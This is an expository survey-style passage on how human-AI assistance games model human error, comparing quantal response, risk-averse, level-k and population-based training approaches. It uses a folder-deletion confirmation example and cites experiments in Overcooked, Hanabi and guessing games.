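Let the person in the confirmation game choose by the logit formula, while the assistant never errs. Carelessness costs 30 points if the assistant acts at once and 1 point if it asks, so its probability is

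$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(30\lambda)} \text{ against Act}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+\exp(\lambda)} \text{ against Ask}.$$

| Precision $\lambda$ | Careless if assistant Acts | Careless if assistant Asks | Average payoff of Act | Average payoff of Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −5.00 | 7.50 |
| 0.05 | 18% | 49% | 4.53 | 7.51 |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 48% | 8.58 | 7.52 |
| 1 | almost never | 27% | 10.00 | 7.73 |
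| 3 | almost never | 4.7% | 10.00 | 7.95 |

The last two columns assume that the assistant commits to one rule and that the person knows which one. Act earns more once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.08. At that low precision, a person is still careless about 8% of the time when a careless request would destroy a folder.

The answer changes if the assistant can't commit and simply responds to the error rate it sees. It should then act whenever carelessness is below 2/29, or 6.9%. Against Act, carelessness falls below that rate when $30\lambda$ exceeds $\ln(27/2) \approx 2.6$, so Act is self-consistent for any $\lambda$ above about 0.087. Against Ask, carelessness stays above 6.9% until $\lambda$ itself reaches 2.6. Between 0.087 and 2.6, then, both rules are self-consistent. (There is also an equilibrium in which the assistant randomises, with carelessness at exactly 2/29.)

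Asking sustains itself because it reduces the consequences of carelessness. At $\lambda = 1$, an assistant that always asks finds that 27% of requests are careless. Acting at once on this mix of requests would average 1.9, compared with 7.7 for asking, so the assistant keeps asking. This reasoning is correct, but the 27% is a result of the asking. If the assistant announced that it would act from now on, people would start to check, and the average would rise to 10.

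Suppose an assistant learns as it works, and its users choose almost at random at first but become more precise with practice. The assistant is right to start by asking. But if it responds only to the current error rate, it will keep asking until $\lambda$ reaches 2.6, long after committing to act would have been better. It can't discover the problem from the data it collects, because it never observes how people behave when it acts.

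Between 0.08 and 0.087, the opposite problem arises. Committing to Act earns more than committing to Ask, but carelessness is still slightly above 6.9%, so an assistant that has promised to act would do better on any single request by breaking its promise and asking. If it does this regularly, people notice and stop checking.

### High stakes and long lists of mistakes

The logit formula leads to strange advice when a mistake could be a disaster. For a person with $\lambda = 0.05$, the table favors asking by a wide margin. Suppose the wrong folder now holds the only copy of someone's work, so that acting on a careless request yields −263 instead of −20. The gap grows to 273 points, and the probability of a careless request under the formula falls to about one in 850,000. Act then averages almost exactly 10, while Ask still averages 7.51. Under the formula, the assistant should therefore ask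 before deleting ordinary folders but delete the irreplaceable one without asking.

This happens because the probability of a mistake falls exponentially as the payoff gap grows, while the damage grows only in proportion to the gap. The expected loss from carelessness is greatest when the gap is about $1.28/\lambda$, here 26 points, and shrinks towards zero beyond that. Myerson's proper equilibrium gives a similar result by assuming that more damaging mistakes are vanishingly rare, while the logit formula does so with mistakes that always keep a positive probability.

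The evidence on large payoffs goes against the logit formula's prediction that errors become rarer when all payoffs are scaled up. Goeree and colleagues cite experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, but people's choices did not become less variable. They remark that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They discuss an alternative for positive payoffs, the power-law rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to $u(a)^{1/\mu}$, where $\mu$ measures the noise. With $\mu = 1$, a person picks the worse option a third of the time, whether the payoffs are 1 and 2 or 100 and 200. Under the logit formula with $\lambda = 1$, the error rate would drop from 27% to practically zero.

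Designers can also keep the logit formula and add a rate of slips that doesn't depend on the stakes. If 1% of requests name the wrong folder regardless of what it contains, the assistant should ask about the irreplaceable folder, because asking is worthwhile there once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.7%.

The formula's results also depend on how finely the designer divides the mistakes. At $\lambda = 0.1$, carelessness against Act has a probability of 4.7%, and Act is the better rule. If the designer replaces "Careless" with three separate entries, say a typo, an outdated name and a name copied from the wrong window, each with the same payoffs as before, their combined probability is $3/(3+\exp(3))$, or 13%. Act now averages 6.1 and Ask about 7.3, so Ask becomes the better rule although nothing about the person has changed. Haile and colleagues trace this kind of result to the assumption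 that the misjudgements are independent, when similar actions ought to have similar misjudgements.

### Can any behavior contradict the theory?

Researchers often choose the precision to match the data, then report that QRE fits well. Haile and colleagues asked how much such a fit can prove. They showed that if the modeller is free to choose the distribution of the misjudgements, QRE can reproduce any behavior in any finite game, as long as every action has positive probability. This holds even if the misjudgements must average zero and be independent across actions, or if they may be dependent but must all have the same distribution.

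The confirmation game shows how easily this works. Suppose the assistant acts at once and people are careless 90% of the time, which seems to contradict the theory. Now assume that people overrate carelessness by 40 points with probability 0.9 and underrate it by 360 points with probability 0.1, so that their errors average zero. Nine times out of ten, being careless seems to be worth 20 and being careful 10, so people choose to be careless, as observed.

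The logit version is less flexible. It rules out carelessness above 50% in this game, and it links behavior in different situations. If people are careless 5% of the time when the assistant acts, $\lambda$ must be about 0.098, and the same people should then be careless 47.5% of the time when it asks. A designer could check that number, and it might well be wrong. Haile and colleagues consider such comparisons between games the most promising tests, but the comparisons need an assumption about how the distribution of misjudgements changes between games. Several studies they cite suggest that it shifts with the size of the payoffs or with experience.

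Goeree and colleagues, replying to an earlier draft, proposed to restrict the choice probabilities directly. In a "regular" QRE:

- every action has a positive probability;
- the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs;
- an action becomes likelier if its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same;
- an action with a higher expected payoff is likelier than one with a lower payoff.

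These conditions can rule out most patterns of play. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if the two choices match and the other wins it if they differ. When Goeree and colleagues raised the first player's prize for one of the two matches from 1 to 9, only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice probabilities were consistent with any regular QRE. The theory also predicts that the first player will choose the action with the bigger prize more often, as people do in the laboratory, whereas the Nash equilibrium predicts no change.

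The reply makes the theory testable, but the conditions are assumptions about people and could fail. Goeree and colleagues themselves show that people may often choose an option with a low expected payoff if it is much harder to evaluate than the rest, though they knew of no systematic evidence that this happens.

The regularity conditions guarantee less than the logit formula but are safer to rely on. For the assistant, they imply that the chance of carelessness is always below 50% and is lower against Act than against Ask. On average, committing to Ask therefore earns between 7.5 and 8, while committing to Act earns between −5 and 10. Without an estimate of how precise people are, the designer can't say which is better on average, only that Act is much riskier.

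### Adding caution

Risk-averse QRE assumes that players dislike that kind of uncertainty. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, proposed it partly because it is easier to compute. If players are noisy and risk-averse to suitable degrees, standard learning procedures find an equilibrium whatever the payoffs, which is not true of Nash equilibrium. They also found settings for the model that reproduce average human play in 13 laboratory games.

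Each player still chooses noisily, but evaluates an action as if an imaginary adversary could alter the partner's behavior for the worse. The adversary pays a penalty for straying from how the partner is expected to behave. If $\pi$ is the expected behavior and $p$ the altered one, a common version values an action at

$$V(a) = \min_p \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(a,\cdot)] + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\pi)\Big\} = -\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-\tau u(a,\cdot)}\big].$$

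KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $\pi$. A larger $\tau$ lowers the penalty for moving $p$ away from $\pi$ and makes the player more cautious. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the value becomes the ordinary average.

Suppose 2% of requests in the confirmation game are careless. Act then averages 9.4 and Ask averages 7.98, so an ordinary assistant acts. With $\tau = 0.1$, the cautious assistant values Act as if the adversary had raised carelessness to 29%. Adding back the penalty makes Act worth 6.8, while Ask is still worth about 8, so the cautious assistant asks. It asks once carelessness exceeds about 1.2%, compared with 6.9% for the ordinary assistant.

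This caution makes the trap described earlier harder to leave. If people respond to the assistant by the logit formula, Act is now self-consistent only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.15 instead of 0.087, and Ask remains self-consistent up to 4.4 instead of 2.6. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, prove a similar result for the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a hare gets a smaller reward regardless of what the other does. Players who are averse to variable returns need more trust before they hunt the stag. Ganguly and colleagues suggest applying the caution to learning instead, by having a program revise its strategy more slowly when its partner is unpredictable. In their simulations, programs that did this kept cooperating almost all the time with very noisy partners.

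### Tests with simulated partners

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of programs with different degrees of risk aversion and compared them with pairs trained towards ordinary QRE or Nash equilibrium. After training, they replaced one partner's move, with probability $\delta$, by a fixed action such as always stepping in the same direction. They measured how much of its original reward the other program kept as $\delta$ rose.

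Their Stag Hunt takes place on a 9-by-9 grid where the players first have to fetch a stag or a hare. Each player earns 4 points if both bring stags and 2 if both bring hares. If they bring different animals, the player with the stag earns 0 and the other earns 2. Less cautious pairs learned to hunt stags and earned about 60 points per episode between them, while the most cautious hunted hares and earned about 20. When the partner began to make mistakes, the cautious programs kept most of their reward and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But these figures are relative to each program's own starting point, so a pair that keeps half of 60 points still earns more than one that keeps all of 20.

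The results favor caution more in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together, because moderately cautious programs earned about as much as the others with their usual partners. When $\delta$ was 0.3, these programs kept 60% to 80% of their reward. Programs trained towards Nash equilibrium kept less than 40%, as did the least cautious of the risk-averse programs and those trained towards ordinary QRE, which allows for noise but adds no caution.

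Gonzales and colleagues also paired programs that had never played together. Moderately cautious programs earned two to three times as much reward as their Nash-trained partners. Since both cooks get the same reward for a delivered soup, the difference presumably comes from the smaller rewards for steps along the way, and it doesn't show that the pair served more soup.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. Each program was trained only once, from a single random starting point, although the tests averaged 200 episodes at each error rate. The paper also defines a larger $\tau$ as more risk-averse, but describes the programs with a smaller $\tau$ as the cautious ones in reporting its experiments. The Stag Hunt results fit the second description, since the programs with a smaller $\tau$ chose hares. Most importantly for the theory, the partners were programs whose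 errors ignored the payoffs. A partner that steps left 30% of the time does so whether the mistake wastes a second or ruins the soup. The experiment therefore tests whether caution protects against trembles, not whether it suits people who take more care when more is at stake.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, found similar benefits with a different training method. In their kitchen game, each cook loses reward for its own movements, and ordinary training always produced pairs in which one cook stood still while the other worked. If two cooks that learned to stand still are paired, they get little done. Cautious programs shared the work, because a cook that relies entirely on its partner loses a lot if the partner stops. This benefit may not carry over to an assistance game, where the two players share one payoff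 and neither gains by leaving the effort to the other.

Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of small language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. When they combined models that had not trained together, the share of problems that both answered correctly rose in all six combinations, from 71% to 85% in the best case. They leave tests with human partners to future work.

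## Expecting people to reason only a few steps ahead

In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose imperfectly but know how often everyone else errs. In level-k models, each person picks the best action given what they expect others to do, but those expectations are wrong because the person stopped reasoning about the others too early. For example, a user might think about what the assistant will do with a request, but not about what the assistant expects of them.

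### Two-thirds of the average

Much of the evidence comes from a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. A player who expects everyone else to have worked this out should guess 22, and one who expects guesses of 22 should guess 15. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero.

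In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play for a prize of about $13. The average first guess was 36.7, and nobody chose zero. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth were at the third step or beyond. Someone who knew the theory and chose zero would have lost, because the best guess was about 25.

Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. Guesses fell quickly, with the median in one group dropping from 35 to 3. But measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps throughout. Nagel explains the fall with a simpler rule: people who had aimed too high aimed lower next time, and people who had aimed too low aimed higher. About 73% of the adjustments followed this rule. So users may get better at working with an assistant without thinking any further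 ahead.

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had found similar depths of reasoning in games played from payoff tables, where people seemed to reason one or two steps or to play the equilibrium. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford later used two-player guessing games and varied the limits and targets from game to game. Each depth of reasoning then implies a different series of guesses, which makes it harder to mistake one depth for another.

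### Levels, hierarchies and noise

The level-k model starts with a level-0 person, who doesn't think about the other players. Most researchers assume this person picks each action with equal probability. A level-1 person chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 person chooses the best response to level 1, and so on.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what people believe. Their level-2 person knows that some players are at level 0 and others at level 1, and best-responds to the mixture. In general, if $f(h)$ is the true share of people at level $h$, a level-$k$ person believes the share is

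$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k,$$

and zero for level $k$ and above. People in this model get the proportions below them right but overlook anyone who thinks as hard as they do. For the shares themselves, Camerer and colleagues use a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. They argue that each extra step strains working memory more than the last, so the ratio of one level's share to the share just below it should shrink as $k$ grows. The Poisson distribution has this property and only one number to estimate. They found that an average of about 1.5 fits many games. It puts 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the remaining 19% higher up.

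With these shares, a level-2 player in the guessing game thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. They therefore expect an average guess of 40 and guess 27 instead of 22. *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) tested whether people hold such mixed beliefs by asking one group to predict how another had played. The predictors often expected a few naive players along with more strategic ones.

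The hierarchy can also predict which of several equilibria people will reach. In the Stag Hunt, suppose a stag is worth 1 to each hunter if everybody joins in, and a hare is worth 0.4 in any case. A level-1 hunter with one partner expects the partner to join half the time, so the stag is the better choice. With two partners, the hunter expects both to join only a quarter of the time, so the hare is better. Everyone at a higher level makes the same choice as level 1. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium for any number of players, but in experiments larger groups settle for the worse outcome more often.

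Stahl and Wilson's own model adds noise. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) calls this model quantal level-k. People at levels 1 and 2 follow the logit formula instead of always choosing the best action. Level-2 people know that level-1 people are noisy, but may be wrong about how noisy. The model needs five numbers: the shares of levels 1 and 2, a precision for each, and the precision that level 2 attributes to level 1.

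The noise matters because a model based only on best responses ignores how much better the best action is than the alternatives. *S Equilibrium* (2023) gives two three-player games in which level-k predicts the same play, with level 1 choosing one action and all higher levels choosing another. People's choices differed significantly between the two games, though their stated beliefs about the other players did not.

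### The confirmation game with a few careless people

In the confirmation game, being careful is the better choice for a person whether the assistant acts or asks, so everyone at level 1 or above is careful. Level-0 people choose at random, so they are careless half the time. The assistant should act only if fewer than 2/29 of requests are careless, which is true when level-0 people make up less than 4/29 of users, or about 14%.

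If the number of steps users reason ahead follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, 22% of users are at level 0, which makes 11% of requests careless. Act then averages 6.7 and Ask averages 7.9. The assistant should ask unless users reason at least two steps ahead on average. In the guessing-game data that Camerer and colleagues collected, the estimated average was about 1 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. By this rule, an assistant should ask the executives and act at once for the other two groups. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate from pooled data is much lower, between 0.51 and 0.59, which would put more than half of all users at level 0.

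This advice avoids two oddities of the logit formula. The rate of carelessness doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so an assistant that asks can't become trapped by carelessness that its questions encourage. Carelessness also doesn't disappear when the stakes rise. If the folder holds the only copy of someone's work and a wrong deletion loses 263, Act averages about −20, so the assistant asks.

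But the model avoids the trap by assuming that nobody adjusts their care to the assistant, which is probably too strong. Quantal level-k allows for some adjustment. Suppose everyone has a precision of 0.1. A level-1 person thinks the assistant acts half the time, so carelessness seems to lose them 15.5 points on average, and they are careless 18% of the time. A level-2 person reasons that an assistant facing random requests would usually ask, so carelessness seems to lose them only about 7.5 points, and they are careless 32% of the time. Surprisingly, the person who thinks further ahead takes less care, because they expect the assistant to catch the error.

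### What does a level-0 person do?

All these results depend on the assumption that a level-0 person is careless half the time. If 22% of users are at level 0, acting becomes the better rule once those users are careless less than 31% of the time. The 50% figure comes from the number of rows in the table, because a level-0 person chooses among them at random. If a designer splits "Careless" into three entries, as in the logit example, that person is careless three-quarters of the time, and acting is better only if fewer than 9% of users are at level 0.

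In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider it implausible that level-0 players, who never think about the other players, choose at random in most games. Even they would avoid an action that always pays everyone very little. Wright and Leyton-Brown let level-0 players follow simple rules, such as choosing the action with the highest minimum payoff, the highest maximum payoff or the fairest result. They searched for the combination of rules that best predicted 13,863 choices in 142 games. A weighted sum of rules with four weights predicted the choices well and greatly improved the predictions of several models that build on level 0.

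Rules like these would reverse the advice in the confirmation game. Being careful has both the better worst case (8 against −20) and the better best case (10 against 7). A level-0 person who follows either rule is therefore always careful, so the assistant should act. That seems too optimistic for real users, since people who mistype a name haven't compared payoffs. Designers would do better to measure how often inattentive users send the wrong name than to derive the rate from a payoff table.

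Researchers can also study more directly how level-0 people behave. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) put 72 students in teams of two. Before seeing their teammate's input, each student suggested a choice and wrote a message arguing for it. Research assistants then classified the reasoning in the messages.

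In the guessing game, 11 students showed no strategic reasoning. Their guesses averaged 50 and were spread widely, much as the standard model assumes. The students who reasoned about others started from an average of 58, which wasn't significantly different. The starting point still affects how researchers classify a guess, because the first two steps from 58 are 38 and 26, instead of the 33 and 22 that follow from 50.

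The assumption about level-0 players failed in a second game. Ten boxes stand in a row, containing 19, 18 and so on down to 11, then 20 at the right-hand end. Each team picks a box and receives its amount, plus a bonus of 20 if the box is immediately to the left of the other team's. The standard model assumes that level-0 players take the 20. A level-1 player should then choose 11, the box next to it, and only a level-9 player would choose 19. People mostly chose 19 and 20. Nine steps of reasoning are hardly plausible, and the messages suggest that the assumption about level 0 is wrong. Of the 31 students whom the assistants placed at level 0, only 12 chose 20, while eight chose 19. The more strategic students also misjudged what the level-0 students would do.

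### Training partners level by level

Hanabi is a card game in which players cooperate to build five stacks of cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints about color or number. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves often develop private codes that fail with other partners. A program that mostly gave hints about numbers scored only about 4 points with a partner that mostly gave hints about colors.

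In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) used levels to keep such codes from arising. Their level-0 player makes random legal moves, so its hints convey only their literal content. They trained the level-1 program to play as well as possible with level 0, level 2 to play with level 1, and so on up to level 5.

Earlier researchers had tried this without success by finishing one level before starting the next. Cui and colleagues trained all five levels at once, regularly giving each program the latest version of the one below it. The lower program begins almost at random and becomes more predictable as it learns, so the program above plays with many versions of its partner and can't rely on the quirks of any one. When they trained the levels in sequence, the top program scored 22.8 with the level-4 partner it had trained with but only 17.0 with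 level-4 partners from other training runs. It lost all its points in about 20% of games with those partners, compared with 0.4% with its own. Training the levels together almost removed this difference.

Cui and colleagues also trained a program as a best response to all five levels, and they intended this program for people to use. About 37% of its training partners came from level 5, 37% from level 4 and 18% from level 3, with few from lower levels.

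To approximate a human partner, the researchers trained "Clone Bot" to imitate the moves in 208,974 games from a website. The table compares their methods, including a cognitive hierarchy whose top program trained mostly with levels 1 and 2.

| Training method | Score with programs from other runs | Score with Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Levels in sequence | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Levels at once | 22.1 | 15.9 |
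| Best response to all levels | 23.3 | 16.6 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 21.4 | 14.6 |

In 2022, the best score with such a partner was 16.6, slightly above the 16.0 of off-belief learning, a related method that needs access to a simulator of the game. The gap between 16.6 and 23.3 suggests that even the best program often misinterpreted human-like play, or that Clone Bot misinterpreted the program's play. Clone Bot also can't learn from its partner during a game, as a person might.

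The cognitive hierarchy's low score suggests that a program can do badly by expecting too little of its partners. Cui and colleagues suggest that low-level partners make hints unreliable, so a program that trains with them learns to give fewer hints. The successful program trained mainly with levels 4 and 5, even though people seldom reason more than two steps in experiments. These levels probably don't correspond to human ones. A level-1 program scored only about 4 points with a copy of itself, because it had learned to play with a partner that moves at random, and even a beginner at Hanabi plays better than that.

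Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared people with the levels produced by off-belief learning. For every card played, they calculated the chance that the play would fail if the player had used only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. People's plays failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The difference was 1.6 points for the level-1 program and rose to 21.7 for level 5. These figures don't show that people reason more deeply than level 5, because in the situations where people and programs used the same conventions, people were no closer to level 5 than to level 2.

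People's main advantage came from hints that indicate a card other than the one they describe. When such a hint was about color, people's plays failed 61 points less often than expected from the hint's literal content, compared with 14 points for level 5. The players belonged to an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions. No level of the hierarchy learned the convention for these hints, and adding levels might not help, since people can learn a convention from each other without deriving it step by step.

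*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses levels in a way that relies less on the theory. Its level-2 program trains with a pool of level-0 and level-1 partners with different abilities. The program has to work out from the game so far which partner it has, and then make the most of that partner's abilities.

### People who try to guess the assistant's goal

People try to work out an assistant's goals as well as predict what it will do. For example, a person and a robot need both an extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire, and each can fetch only one. The hydrant is closer to both of them. If the robot expects the person to go for the hydrant whatever it does, it will make the longer trip to the extinguisher. But if the person is watching to see which tool the robot is going for, it can walk towards the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to them.

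Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built an assistant for such situations. Their level-0 person isn't random. They recorded 190 online workers as they moved towards assigned goals on a grid, and trained a neural network to imitate them. It predicted 79% of new moves correctly, while assuming that people take the shortest path predicted only 45%. The level-1 person then assumes that the assistant moves like this level-0 person, and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal:

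$$B(g \mid \text{moves so far}) \propto B_0(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi_0(a_i \mid s_i, g).$$

Here $B_0(g)$ is the person's initial belief that the assistant has goal $g$, and $\pi_0$ is the imitating network. An assistant makes the same calculation about a person.

In the main experiment, 400 workers each played 30 games with one of five assistants. The person could reach a blue star or a blue triangle, and the assistant a green star or a green triangle. They couldn't talk, and they earned points only if both reached the same shape without colliding. The assistant trained with the level-1 model did significantly better than the other four, including one trained only with the imitating network and two trained with many different partners. In one layout, it first moved upward, which showed that it was heading for the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. An assistant trained with itself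 first moved downward, which didn't show its goal, and only 5 of 13 people matched it.

In a simpler version of the task, the belief model matched people's guesses about another player's goal only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that assumes people expect shortest paths. People guessed correctly just 59% of the time, so their guesses may not have had much of a pattern to predict. The assistant may therefore have helped mainly because its training rewarded movements that are easy to interpret, rather than because it predicted people's beliefs accurately.

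An assistant trained for a person who watches it also performs worse if the person doesn't. In simulations with partners who ignored the assistant's movements, the belief-based assistant earned 0.58 per game, compared with 0.63 for the one trained with the imitating network. With partners who inferred the assistant's goal, the belief-based assistant earned 0.77 and the other earned 0.66.

### Do people have a stable level?

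A designer who estimates a user's level once may not be able to rely on that estimate in other situations. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) reports an experiment in which the same people played two families of games. People's levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other. Levels in the two families weren't correlated, so knowing that Ann reasoned more deeply than Bob in one didn't help predict who would do so in the other. Direct tests of strategic reasoning generally didn't predict people's levels either.

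Some differences between people do seem systematic. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) classified a substantial fraction of players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as level 1 or 2, using their strategies and their beliefs about others' strategies. People with higher cognitive ability or more experience tended to reason at higher levels. A designer could use these findings to predict that experts will think further ahead on average, but not to rank two users on a new task.

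The share of people at each level also changes. This matters for an assistant that serves many people, which might need to know only the shares and not each person's level. Wang and colleagues placed 11 of 72 students at level 0 in the guessing game and 31 of the same 72 in the game with boxes. If these were the shares in the confirmation game, asking would be better by 0.2 points with the first set and by more than 4 with the second. Camerer and colleagues report that the average depth roughly doubled when the prize rose from $1 to $4 per round. In unpublished data on games where players must interpret each other's signals, the average fell below one. They suspect that people weigh the benefit of another step against the effort. If so, the same users might reason more steps ahead when an assistant makes its behavior easier to predict.

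Unstable levels do the most harm when the assistant learns about one user over time. An assistant might start with a 22% probability that the user is at level 0 and assume that the user's level never changes. If it asks about the first request and finds that the request was correct, the probability drops to 12.6%. That is below the 14% threshold for asking, so the assistant stops asking. After five correct requests the probability is 0.9%, low enough for the assistant to delete the only copy of someone's work without asking. But those five requests may all have concerned ordinary folders, and the user may be less careful with the folder that holds the only copy.

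## Training the assistant with many imperfect partners

If people's depth of reasoning changes from one task to the next, a designer might prefer not to estimate it. On the last of the four views, the assistant doesn't need a theory of human error because it can learn from practice. Its designer puts it in a simulation with partners who are clumsy, stubborn or half-trained and rewards it for doing well with all of them. The assistant learns how its partners go wrong and how to respond, so nobody has to choose a precision or guess how many users are at level 0.

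### The Overcooked kitchen

Most of the evidence comes from a research version of the video game Overcooked, which Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. At each step, a cook can move one square, stay put, or use whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the difficulty comes only from the partner's behavior, as Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) note in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*.

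There are five standard kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily get in each other's way. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks do best if they both walk in the same direction. Counter Circuit is a longer loop where it often helps to pass onions across a counter. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer than the other to some of the supplies. In Forced Coordination, a barrier leaves one cook with the onions and plates and the other with the pots and the serving counter, so neither can make soup alone.

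### Why practice with copies fails

The simplest way to train a program for such a game is self-play, in which copies of the program play together and improve by trial and error. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, show a weakness of this method in a very simple game. Four players start in the middle of a grid and earn the most when each stands on a different goal. The four goals can be divided among the players in 24 equally good ways. Each group of copies settled on one of these and scored 990. When the researchers mixed players from different training runs, the average score fell to 77.

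The same thing happens in Overcooked. In the Coordination Ring layout, self-trained programs scored 287 with copies of themselves and 41 with programs from other training runs. In Forced Coordination, the score fell from 200 to 10. Asymmetric Advantages was the exception, with scores of 500 and 499, probably because the layout makes the division of labor obvious.

Cooks can agree on what to make and still fail to work together. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) use a kitchen with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of a divider, so the cooks must settle on one without talking, and they have only 40 steps. Programs succeeded every time with the partners they had learned with, but only 18.75% of the time with strangers. Even programs that always made the same salad often failed together, which suggests that they also relied on private signals,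 much like the Hanabi programs' private codes.

Self-play also gives a program little practice with mistakes, because a copy that has learned to play well rarely makes any. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when human players in Cramped Room left plates on several counters, the programs stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they could carry out every step that was needed. In the confirmation game, self-play leads to Careful and Act, and the resulting assistant deletes the wrong folder the first time a real user is careless.

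### Copying recorded play

An obvious remedy is to train the assistant with an imitation of people as its partner. The designer can build this imitation through behavior cloning, in which a neural network learns from recorded games to predict a person's next action from the current situation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) treats this prediction as an ordinary classification task, with one class for each possible action.

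Carroll and colleagues recorded online workers playing in pairs. They discarded low-scoring games, leaving 12 to 17 per kitchen, and built two imitations of the players from separate sets of games. One served as a training partner and the other as a "human proxy", a stand-in for people in tests. Ahmad and colleagues credit this work with making programs more robust, but object that recording people is slow and expensive.

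The imitations also copied people poorly. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that they stand in one place most of the time because they learned from so little data. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by imitations and by people in three kitchens, and found that the imitations didn't do everything that people did. Discarding the low-scoring games probably made this worse, because it removed the clumsiest players, the ones an assistant most needs to be ready for.

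### Populations of different skill

In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues published a method that needs no human data, called fictitious co-play. They trained several programs by self-play and saved each one at different stages. The early versions play badly, the middle ones play passably and the final ones play well. A new program then trains with all of them to maximize its average score,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\text{score}(\pi, \pi^p)\big],$$

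where $\mathcal{P}$ is the population of partners and $\pi^p$ a partner drawn from it. The partners no longer learn during this stage, so they can't develop a private code with the new program.

Later methods varied the partners in other ways. Maximum-entropy training rewards the population for behaving unpredictably as a group. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives partners hidden preferences, such as a liking for picking up onions or a dislike of delivering soup. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated players or recordings of people so that it can generate any number of new partners.

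In the confirmation game, suppose a third of the partners are untrained and careless half the time, a third are half-trained and careless 10% of the time, and a third are always careful. On average, 20% of requests are careless, well above the 6.9% threshold, so the assistant learns to ask. If it can remember the current partner's requests, it learns to start acting without asking after four correct requests in a row. But if the designer leaves out the untrained partners, only 5% of requests are careless, and the assistant learns to act from the start. The designer's choice of partners therefore has the same effect as writing down a theory of error.

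### Blocking states

Half-trained partners make fairly haphazard mistakes. Kang and colleagues wanted partners who are competent but do things in an unusual way, so they penalize a partner for entering a certain state, such as standing on a particular square with an onion. The partner's reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the next state is blocked}],$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty. In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the partner gets closer to the blocked state. A cook who can't take the usual route around the ring learns to take another. The assistant spends half its training with such partners and half with copies of itself. It receives the ordinary reward, and nobody tells it which state is blocked.

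Some states are essential, and a cook who never picks up a plate is useless as a partner. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much the team loses when a state $s$ is blocked, $\Delta V(s)$, and choose states with probability

$$P(s) \propto e^{-w\,\Delta V(s)}.$$

The weight $w$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the costliest blocks gradually become rare.

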